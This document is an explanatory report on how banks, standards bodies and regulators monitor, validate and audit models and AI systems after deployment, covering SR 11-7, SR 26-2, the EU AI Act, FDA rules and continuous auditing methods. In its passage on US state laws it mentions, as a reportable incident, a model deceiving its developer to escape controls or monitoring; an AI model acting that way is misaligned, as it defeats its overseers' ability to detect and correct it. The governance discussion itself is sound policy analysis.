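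- Ongoing monitoring confirmed that the bank had implemented the model correctly, was using it as intended and was getting the expected performance.
- Outcomes analysis compared the model's forecasts with what happened. It included back-testing, which uses a period that played no part in building the model.

Monitoring began when the bank first used the model for actual business, and repeated many of the tests from development. Staff checked that the data were accurate and complete and that nobody had altered the code without approval, a step called "process verification". They also benchmarked the model by comparing its results with those of another model or data source. Someone had to investigate any difference, though it did not prove the model wrong, since the benchmark was only another prediction.

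Banks were also to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignored or reversed the model's output. If overrides were frequent, or if they consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. When forecasts took years to check, banks needed early-warning measures in the meantime, though these did not replace back-testing over the full period.

SR 11-7 made monitoring part of validation rather than a separate job for operators, which brought it closer to NIST's approach. It also applied its expectation of independence to monitoring. Validators were generally not supposed to be responsible for developing or using the model, or to have a stake in the outcome. The agencies accepted that developers and users could do some of the work best, as long as an independent party critically reviewed it. A lending department could therefore produce the monthly figures for its own credit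 model if the validators reviewed them.

The model's owner, normally the business unit that used it, remained responsible for it. Risk-control staff managed the independent validation and had the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit assessed whether the whole arrangement was effective, without repeating the validation. Auditors checked that validations happened on time, that the list of models was complete and that the data were reliable. They also judged whether the validators had the right incentives to report problems. Audit staff who had done validation work could not take part in the overall assessment. The OCC (2023) similarly separated the roles of front line units, independent risk management and internal audit in its standards for certain large banks.

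### SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve published it in SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Part of validation, with process verification, benchmarking and analysis of overrides | Still part of validation, but the passage on monitoring names none of those three methods |
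| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither develop nor use the model | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Results consistently outside the limits | The bank should redevelop the model | Adjustment or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework and report its findings to the board | Generally evaluates the practices, if the bank includes it in model risk management |

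Monitoring lost less in the revision than the other two activities did, and in some cases banks now depend on it more. If a bank considers a model immaterial, managing its risk may consist of listing it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. If an urgent business need leads a bank to use a model before validation is complete, closer monitoring is one of the suggested safeguards. In both cases, the monitoring figures may be most of what the bank knows about the model.

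The change to validation is one of degree. The agencies had already said in 2011 that they would judge independence by actions and outcomes, and the new text still describes effective challenge as the work of people with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But it no longer states a general expectation that validators be people other than the developers and users. A bank can now argue more easily that a rigorous review by close colleagues is enough. An outsider can see reporting lines on an organisation chart but would find it hard to check how rigorous the review was.

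The new text replaces a page of internal audit duties with a short passage that does not assume every bank will involve its auditors. Auditors who are involved have much the same job as before. They evaluate whether the practices are rigorous and effective, and whether the bank follows its policies.

The guidance is not enforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already clarified in 2025 that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. The April bulletin also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on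 credit scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. A conventional credit score therefore falls within it, but an AI agent that collects documents from applicants and approves loans does not. Banks must decide on suitable safeguards for the excluded systems under their own risk management practices. The agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

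The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test, monitor and challenge generative and agentic AI. If so, the exclusion lets banks choose their answers but gives them little idea which ones would satisfy an examiner.

A month before the revision, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers were warning that the United States was replacing supervisors with internal auditors, which could compromise independence. If supervisors do less, banks' own auditors matter more, yet SR 26-2 makes the auditors' role in model risk management optional.

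### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. The framework has sixteen components under six pillars: Purpose, Risk, Control, Oversight, Resilience and Assurance.

Performance monitoring is under Oversight, the pillar that establishes who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. Testing and internal audit are under Assurance, which provides evidence that the safeguards continue to work. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may set its metrics, alarm limits and escalation based on how serious a failure would be, how autonomously the system acts and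 how quickly it changes. Besides average performance, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, an agent that pays 99.99% of invoices correctly could still send one very large payment to a fraudster.

The OCC's framework groups testing with audit, as evidence about the safeguards, and monitoring with accountability. This differs from NIST's Measure function, which includes both testing and monitoring, and from SR 11-7. The placement appears deliberate, because the OCC lists human oversight and cybersecurity under two pillars each but does not also list monitoring under Assurance. This suggests that a bank's monitoring reports show that someone is watching the system, but that the bank needs other evidence to show that the monitoring is effective.

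However, the OCC does not explain its grouping, and the boundaries are loose. Model risk management, which can include both validation and monitoring, comes under Control, while vendor management comes under Assurance. Testing is also not always independent, since that may depend on how important the use is. An examiner could therefore find that the same team produced both the monitoring figures and the tests meant to support them.

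The framework is also not binding. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that treats monitoring and assurance as the same thing therefore breaks no rule in the framework, though banks will probably read it to find out what examiners may ask.

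### The same division outside banking

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, covers monitoring. The organisation decides what to measure, how and when, and keeps the results as evidence. Under clause 9.2, it conducts internal audits at planned intervals to check whether its management system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard. It must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial. Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the monitoring results and audit findings together and decides what to change.

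Clause 9.1 mainly covers the management system, meaning the organisation's policies and procedures for AI, rather than any particular model. Monitoring of individual AI systems is among the safeguards listed in an annex, and an organisation can leave out a safeguard if it justifies the omission. A hospital could therefore have excellent records of staff training and risk meetings under clause 9.1, but its evidence that its triage model still worked would depend on the annex. The management review requires named executives to consider the monitoring and audit results together, which the three lines leave vague.

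The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote its June 2021 AI accountability framework from the auditor's point of view. For each of four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring), the framework lists practices for the agency, with questions and procedures for the auditor. Under monitoring, GAO says an agency should plan continuous or routine checks, decide how much drift it will accept, and document the results and any corrective action. The agency should also assess whether the system is still useful before keeping or expanding it.

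The agency monitors its own system, and GAO's auditors ask whether it has a plan, how it chose its limits and what it did when the system exceeded them. In the triage hospital, an auditor would ask why the alarm limit was 85% and not 88%, a question that requires some understanding of the model. GAO is outside the agencies it audits, so it is more independent than a bank's internal auditors, who share an employer with the people they examine. That shared employer is one reason some researchers want continuous outside audits of AI companies.

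### A credit model with an ignored alarm

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide on personal loans. It makes 5,000 loans a quarter, and the model predicts that 4% of the borrowers, or 200, will default within a year. A year is a long time to wait, so the bank also counts the borrowers who fall at least 30 days behind in their first four months. It expects 2%, or 100.

If borrowers ran into trouble independently, the standard deviation of that count would be about 10. The validators therefore set the alarm limit at 130, three standard deviations above the expected figure. But borrowers' troubles are linked, since a recession hits many of them at once, so a count above 130 is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the model is faulty. The bank's policy requires the lending department to report every breach within 30 days to the model risk unit, a second-line team that includes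 the validators.

By the end of July, 150 of the borrowers who took out loans between January and March have fallen behind. The analyst in the lending department records the breach. The head of lending writes "seasonal" next to it and closes the alert. The next two quarters' figures are 155 and 160, and the head of lending closes those alerts too. By the end of the following March, 310 of the first 5,000 borrowers have defaulted, compared with the predicted 200. In the eight months since the first alert, the bank has made about 13,000 more loans using the same model.

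The monitoring report contains the figures, the limit and the dates of the three breaches. It is accurate, and it was available eight months before the default figures confirmed the problem. But it does not give the cause. Its main reader, the lending department, also had a reason to play it down, because a model that underestimates defaults lets the department approve more loans. SR 11-7 warned that users are less likely to challenge a model when its results benefit them.

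The validators discover the problem only when they receive the default figures. They split the 5,000 borrowers by how they applied. Of the 3,000 who came through branches, 123 defaulted, or 4.1%, close to the prediction. Of the 2,000 who came through a price comparison website, 187 defaulted, or 9.4%. The developers had built the model on branch customers alone, before the bank began to accept applications from the website. In their report, the validators conclude that the model is still sound for branch customers but unsuitable for website customers, and recommend that the bank stop using it for website customers until the developers rebuild it.

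Internal audit investigates why nobody acted sooner. The auditors find that the head of lending, whose bonus depends on loan volume, could close alerts without anyone else's agreement. The model risk unit received no reports of breaches for nine months and did not ask why. The auditors also sample 60 alerts from the bank's other models and find that the owners closed nine of them in the same way. They tell the board that the bank's procedure for handling alerts is ineffective and recommend that only the model risk unit be able to close one.

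Each report would be incomplete without the others. With only the validators' report, the bank would repair this model but leave the other nine alerts closed. It would repair the procedure if it had only the audit report, but might keep lending to website customers based on faulty scores.

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, criticises AI oversight that ends once someone has reported a problem. Alsayed argues that monitoring identifies what a system is doing, while assurance should determine whether its use remains acceptable, with set procedures for restricting or reassessing it. Alsayed works for an AI assurance firm and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the credit case supports it. The bank had good monitoring and a written rule about what to do next, but it let the person with the most to lose decide whether the rule applied.

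The bank's position would also depend on which guidance was in force. SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year, so a review due in the autumn could have caught the first breach. Under SR 26-2, the bank could have scheduled the review for later without being criticized for the timing. Examiners could still act if they judged that ignoring the alarms was an unsafe or unsound practice.

### Do audits check only the paperwork?

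Critics of this approach say that auditors can end up examining documents about a system instead of the system itself. Suppose the validators had set the bank's alarm limit at 200 late borrowers instead of 130. None of the three quarters would have triggered an alert. An auditor who checked only that the monitoring reports were on time, complete and signed would have found nothing wrong, even though defaults were more than one and a half times the forecast.

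Much of an auditor's ordinary work can go wrong in this way. Under SR 11-7, auditors checked that policies existed, that staff followed them and that documentation met the bank's standards. An organisation can pass a check against its own requirements by setting undemanding requirements. American Banker makes a similar point about the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, noting that Enron had a risk committee, its auditor Arthur Andersen had quality controls, and WorldCom had an internal audit department. WorldCom fits the point less well, because its internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002 by going through the accounts themselves.

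Defenders of the approach can reply that the fault is sometimes in the paperwork. Even thorough testing of the credit model would not have revealed who closed the alerts. They can add that auditors do not have to test every model, because validators already do. The auditors' job is to make sure that the validators are competent, objective and influential enough to be believed. SR 11-7 expected auditors to know enough about modelling to judge this, and such an auditor would ask why a bank that expected 100 late borrowers had set its limit at 200. The auditor could also recalculate the figures for a sample of loans and compare them with the monitoring reports, as the outside reviewer did with the triage model.

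This reply answers the objection only if the organisation has real validators and its auditors check more than the signatures. These conditions are easiest to meet for models like the bank's, which make numerical forecasts that later prove right or wrong. They are much harder to meet for a generative system that writes to customers or an agent that handles their complaints. There may be no single correct answer to compare its output with, and the practitioners whom NIST consulted reported a lack of trusted methods and standards for monitoring. If the validators have no good test of such a system, an auditor who relies on their work can check only the paperwork.

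## Monitoring as a legal duty once a product is on the market

Under EU product law, a company must show that a regulated product meets legal requirements before selling it. After the sale, the company must track how the product performs and report serious harm, and public authorities can order the product repaired or withdrawn. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies this scheme to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Unlike NIST's framework and the American guidance for banks, the Act is binding, and authorities can fine companies that break it.

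The dividing line is "placing on the market", when a company first supplies a system for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. For a system that a company supplies directly to its first user or builds for its own use, the equivalent is "putting into service". Most research, development and testing before these moments falls outside the Act, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026). The Act's main duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer, and lighter ones on the operator.

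Two groups of AI systems are high-risk under the Act. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and sorting emergency patients. The second is AI that is itself a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment. If the triage hospital were in the EU, its model would probably belong to both groups.

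### Duties before the sale

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment of each high-risk system, covering matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, such as software for ranking job applicants, providers carry out this assessment themselves and need no outside approval. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, which also requires a notified body for most medical software.

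The triage developer would have to follow medical-device law, because a 2026 amendment settled that systems that fall into both groups use the product procedure. An outside examiner would assess its system, but not the hiring vendor's. In either case, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity, accepting responsibility for the system's compliance.

Article 9 requires a risk-management system that runs for as long as the AI system does. Before the sale, the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. After the sale, the provider must also evaluate any risks that appear in its monitoring data. If the triage developer learned of the March fault, it would have to add missing breathing rates to its list of risks and decide whether a warning on the screen was enough.

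Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality-management system that assigns staff responsibilities and includes written procedures for testing, handling modifications, monitoring and reporting incidents. The monitoring plan is also part of the technical documentation that the provider prepares before the sale, so a notified body can object to a poor plan before monitoring begins. If the provider assesses itself, nobody else has to read the plan until an authority asks for it.

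### Duties after the sale

Article 26 requires operators to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and pass relevant information to the provider. If an operator has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, so the division of work between lenders, validators and auditors can continue under the Act.

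*Article 72*, as amended, requires the provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout the AI system's life. The data can come from operators or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems. The effort can vary with the technology and the risks.

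A provider can detect some problems sooner than a single operator can, because it can pool data from many operators. Suppose ten hospitals use the triage model with the same charting software, and the software update reaches all of them in the same week. Each hospital's analyst needs four weeks of data to judge the model. With outcomes from all ten hospitals, the provider would have about 200 intensive-care cases after one week, enough to tell whether a fall from 92% to 81% was due to chance. But Article 72 gives the provider no power to demand those outcomes, so it would probably have to secure them by contract.

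Article 72 also requires the provider to judge its monitoring data against a fixed standard, the Act's requirements. Monitoring resembles an audit in this respect, but the company that profits from the product carries it out.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) reproduces in draft guidance, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or, in some cases, the operator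 becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

The provider may file an incomplete first report if a full one follows. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This may be awkward for a developer that normally fixes faults within hours, since the quickest repair could destroy the evidence.

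Medical devices already have their own incident rules, so Article 73 of the AI Act requires their providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient died after a triage model gave a faulty score, the developer would report the death under medical-device law. But if the model consistently gave lower scores to patients from one ethnic group, the developer might have to report that under Article 73.

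It may be hard to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem, particularly for high-risk systems. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

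### Market surveillance by authorities

Under the Act, providers carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their systems to see whether the systems need immediate corrective or preventive action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). Public authorities carry out market surveillance, which means checking that products and companies comply with the law. They can demand documents, inspect premises, and order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. When a provider reports a serious incident, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

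Authorities rely on incident reports, complaints and their own inspections rather than measuring every product's performance from week to week, so if the triage developer's monitoring missed the March fault, the authority would probably miss it too. It could later ask for the monitoring plan and the figures, much as an auditor would, but unlike an auditor, it could also impose a penalty.

National authorities do most of this work. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. The office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either group send their incident reports to the office,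 which can inspect premises, order access to systems and appoint independent auditors to help it. For AI in the large platforms, the office starts with the risk assessments and yearly independent audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of them.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, postponed much of the high-risk regime because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text gives these dates.

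| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk classification and requirements, including Articles 9, 17 and 26, for Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same provisions for Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 43, 72 and 73 | From 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |
| Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply | Only after a significant change in design |
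| Systems in that position that are intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The third row has caused some confusion. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a policy tracker entry, lists monitoring and incident reporting as binding since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. That follows from the wording, since the Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements against which providers must check their systems do not apply yet. The duties will therefore probably have no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest, though the Omnibus does not state this expressly.

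The exemption for existing systems could last for years. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A hiring vendor that made its first sale in November 2027 could keep supplying private employers with no monitoring duty under the Act. A significant redesign would end the exemption, which gives the vendor a reason to keep the old design.

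The template for monitoring plans also became voluntary. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of elements that every plan had to contain, by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called for removing that requirement, and the final law removed it. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. Lawmakers argued that this would let providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. A hiring tool and a heart monitor do need different plans, but without a common minimum, an authority will find it harder to compare plans or show that one is inadequate.

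### The largest general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules because nobody can assess them for a single intended use. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

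Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories assess a model's systemic risks before release and have independent external evaluators test it. Signatories can skip the external test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. After release, they collect evidence from sources such as user feedback and reporting channels, and give outside evaluators free access to the model to study it further. For their most capable models, they must update their report to the AI Office at least every six months. The Code gives outsiders a role before and after release, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool can do all of its own assessment and monitoring.

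The Code sets the same incident deadlines as Article 73 for deaths and critical infrastructure, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model.

Two US states have also passed incident-reporting laws for the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The duty applies whether or not the model has been sold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1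 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under either law, a developer with weak monitoring could have little to report, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical software for much longer than the EU has regulated AI. Most AI devices reach the US market through "510(k) clearance", in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Devices with no predecessor, or with higher risks, go through more demanding routes. Clearance is based mainly on tests done before the device is sold, and it generally doesn't require the manufacturer to keep publishing or submitting performance figures, though the FDA can order follow-up studies for some devices.

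The main routine duty after the sale is to report adverse events. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

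This system works best when a device fails visibly, as a pump does when it stops. In the triage hospital's bad four weeks, the model missed 15 of the 80 patients who needed intensive care. At its usual rate it would have missed about six, so the fault accounted for roughly nine. The fault was detectable only from the number of misses, because nobody could have told from a single record whether the fault had caused that miss. A nurse would therefore have had little reason to file a report.

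On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It noted that changes in clinical practice, patients or data can alter a device's performance, and that tests on past data may not predict it. The agency asked which metrics, data sources and methods people already used, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' behaviour affected the results. The request, which closed on 1 December 2025, was not guidance and created no new duties. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions and widened the range of tools that it does not intend to regulate as devices, which reduces what their makers must prove before sale and report afterwards.

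### Real incidents compared with the rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of these safeguards in real AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They kept 480 incidents from 2020–2026, after removing misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring. They then coded each incident against nine provisions of the AI Act, NIST's framework and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, using automated keyword searches and details such as who detected the problem.

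The study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of the 480 incidents. It also found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough for Article 73. In 57.5% of all incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, usually after the harm had become public. Only 24 incidents came to light through internal monitoring. The rest were revealed by journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases.

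The study labels incidents without such evidence "non-compliant", but they were not proven to break the law. Articles 72 and 73 did not apply for most of the period, and many of the incidents had no connection to the EU. Companies also rarely publish their monitoring records. Of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, 92.2% lacked enough evidence for any conclusion. The database leaves out problems that companies found and fixed quietly, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, so the small share detected internally is weak evidence of how often monitoring works.

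The study's most striking comparison is weaker than it looks. It coded 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others, and suggests that internal monitoring may improve compliance. But the way an incident was detected was one of the signs used to code compliance, so an incident found by monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The study's NIST categories are also unreliable. It treats MANAGE 4 as the provision on shutting systems down, which NIST puts under MANAGE 2.4.

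The public usually cannot tell whether anyone was monitoring a system when it failed. The AI Act will only partly change this, because monitoring plans and incident reports go to authorities and the Act does not require providers to publish them.

### A decision that someone must sign

The best argument for a legal line is that it makes a particular company answerable at a particular time. The provider signs the declaration of conformity, so an authority that later finds a fault knows whom to contact and which claims to check. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

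The line between pre-release testing and monitoring also means that a provider under the AI Act has to decide that its product is ready and take responsibility for that judgement. Without that line, a company could put a half-tested product into use and describe the remaining tests as monitoring. Customers benefit too, because a hospital that buys a model with a declaration of conformity does not have to repeat the developer's tests.

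But the law makes companies responsible for monitoring and lets them decide much of how to divide the work internally. In the credit example, the head of lending closed three alarms about rising defaults. The AI Act could make the bank liable for poor monitoring if its model counted as AI, but it has no rule on who may close an alarm. That still depends on internal safeguards of the kind bank supervisors and auditors recommend.

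Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of a product after the sale can remain liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by an update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike a toaster manufacturer, a developer that can change its model after release still has this control, so it can be liable for later defects.

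### Systems that change after approval

Critics of the product-safety approach object that the approved system may no longer exist a month later. Developers retrain models, add features and replace components, and operators change the settings. The Act addresses this mainly through the concept of "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current operator will continue to use it (SpringLex, 2024). Whoever makes the change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

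Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts to use it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider. Other changes are much harder to classify:

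- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that is noticeably more or less accurate.

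Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish criteria and lists of examples, as EU medical-device authorities have done for software. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and companies would benefit from predictable rules. But authorities need such rules too, because without them each provider will decide for itself whether its update is routine.

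Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Under the Act, if a system continues to learn after the sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. In the United States, Congress gave the FDA a similar power in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

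Suppose the triage developer plans to retrain its model every January. Its plan might require each new version to flag at least 90% of intensive-care patients and no more than 15% of the others, when tested on records not used in training. It might also require the model to flag at least 88% of intensive-care patients in every age group. A version that flagged 93% of these patients overall but only 84% of those over 80 would fail, even though its overall rate had improved. If the plan covered only adults, the developer could not use it to extend the model to children.

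Such plans are the better option when a developer can predict its changes, because a regulator or notified body can examine the tests before they are needed. They also tempt providers to define the first assessment broadly, and Schnurr notes that providers can choose its breadth strategically. A broad enough definition could turn almost any later change into a planned one, and where providers assess themselves, no outsider has to approve it.

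Neither approach deals well with changes outside the system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. The first system's developer updates it under an approved plan, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores that differ from those in its own tests, and its alerts may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The triage hospital's March fault was similar, because new charting software caused it and the model stayed the same. No rule on modifications would have required a new assessment in either case, so monitoring would have to catch the faults. Article 72's duty to analyse interactions with other AI systems would help with the ward system only if its provider learned of the update.

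The rules are harder still to apply to general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk-management standards were written for systems with narrow tasks. A chat assistant has no initial conformity assessment for a single purpose, so there is no approved baseline to measure changes against. Schnurr warns that if the developer adds the ability to plan and use other software, the assistant may begin to contribute to high-risk work, such as choosing between job applicants, even though no operator deployed it for that purpose. It is unclear under the Act who would then be the provider.

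## The case for continuous scrutiny by outsiders

In the three approaches described so far, insiders do most of the continuous monitoring. Outsiders come in occasionally, such as an auditor once a year or a public authority after an incident. Some researchers and public-interest advocates think this division is wrong for AI that changes quickly, and want outsiders to scrutinize it continuously too.

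### Why occasional visits may not be enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a system can change so much between audits that an accurate conclusion becomes misleading within days or weeks. The developer of a chat assistant can change its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use without changing the model, and any of these changes can make harmful output more likely. In the triage hospital, a reviewer who approved the model in January would not have known about the charting software that disrupted it in March.

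The operator also holds the evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share internal information, they usually do so under one-off contracts that let them influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish.

Finally, the people harmed may not appear in the operator's figures. The triage analyst counts intensive-care patients whom the model missed. That count leaves out a patient with a broken hip who waits five hours because the model wrongly sent others ahead, and another who gives up waiting and goes home. The hospital isn't hiding these patients, but it chose the measure to answer a different question.

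These points support different remedies. Rapid change is a reason to check more often, which the operator could do without outsiders. The operator's control over the evidence and over what counts as harm is a reason to involve outsiders. Proposals for continuous scrutiny differ in which of these problems they mainly address.

### Continuous auditing of AI systems

Internal auditors have long run frequent automated checks, known as continuous auditing to distinguish them from the monitoring that management is responsible for. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki applied the idea to AI in 2022. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes a statistical version. The auditor turns each desired property, such as fairness or safety, into a measurable limit, then keeps estimating the risk that the live system is breaking it, and someone has to intervene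 if that risk becomes too high.

Frequent checks raise the overall chance of a false alarm, a problem that an annual audit mostly avoids. Suppose an auditor tests the triage model every week with a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 52 weeks, a sound model has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a family of "anytime-valid" methods that keep the overall chance of a false alarm low however often the auditor looks.

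A simple method of this kind works like a series of bets. To test the hospital's requirement that the model miss no more than 10% of intensive-care patients, the auditor starts with a score of 1, doubles it each time the model misses such a patient, and multiplies it by 8/9 each time the model catches one. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the auditor checks it after every patient for years.

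In the hospital's four bad weeks, the model missed 15 of 80 patients. An auditor who started the score at the beginning of that period would have had a score of about 15.5 at the end, just short of the limit. Another 4 misses among the next 20 patients would have raised it to about 38. The analyst's own alarm was a little faster, but it has no such guarantee over a whole year of checking. The betting method also has a drawback, because its score shrinks while the model works well, so the auditor has to restart it from time to time and accept a few more false alarms.

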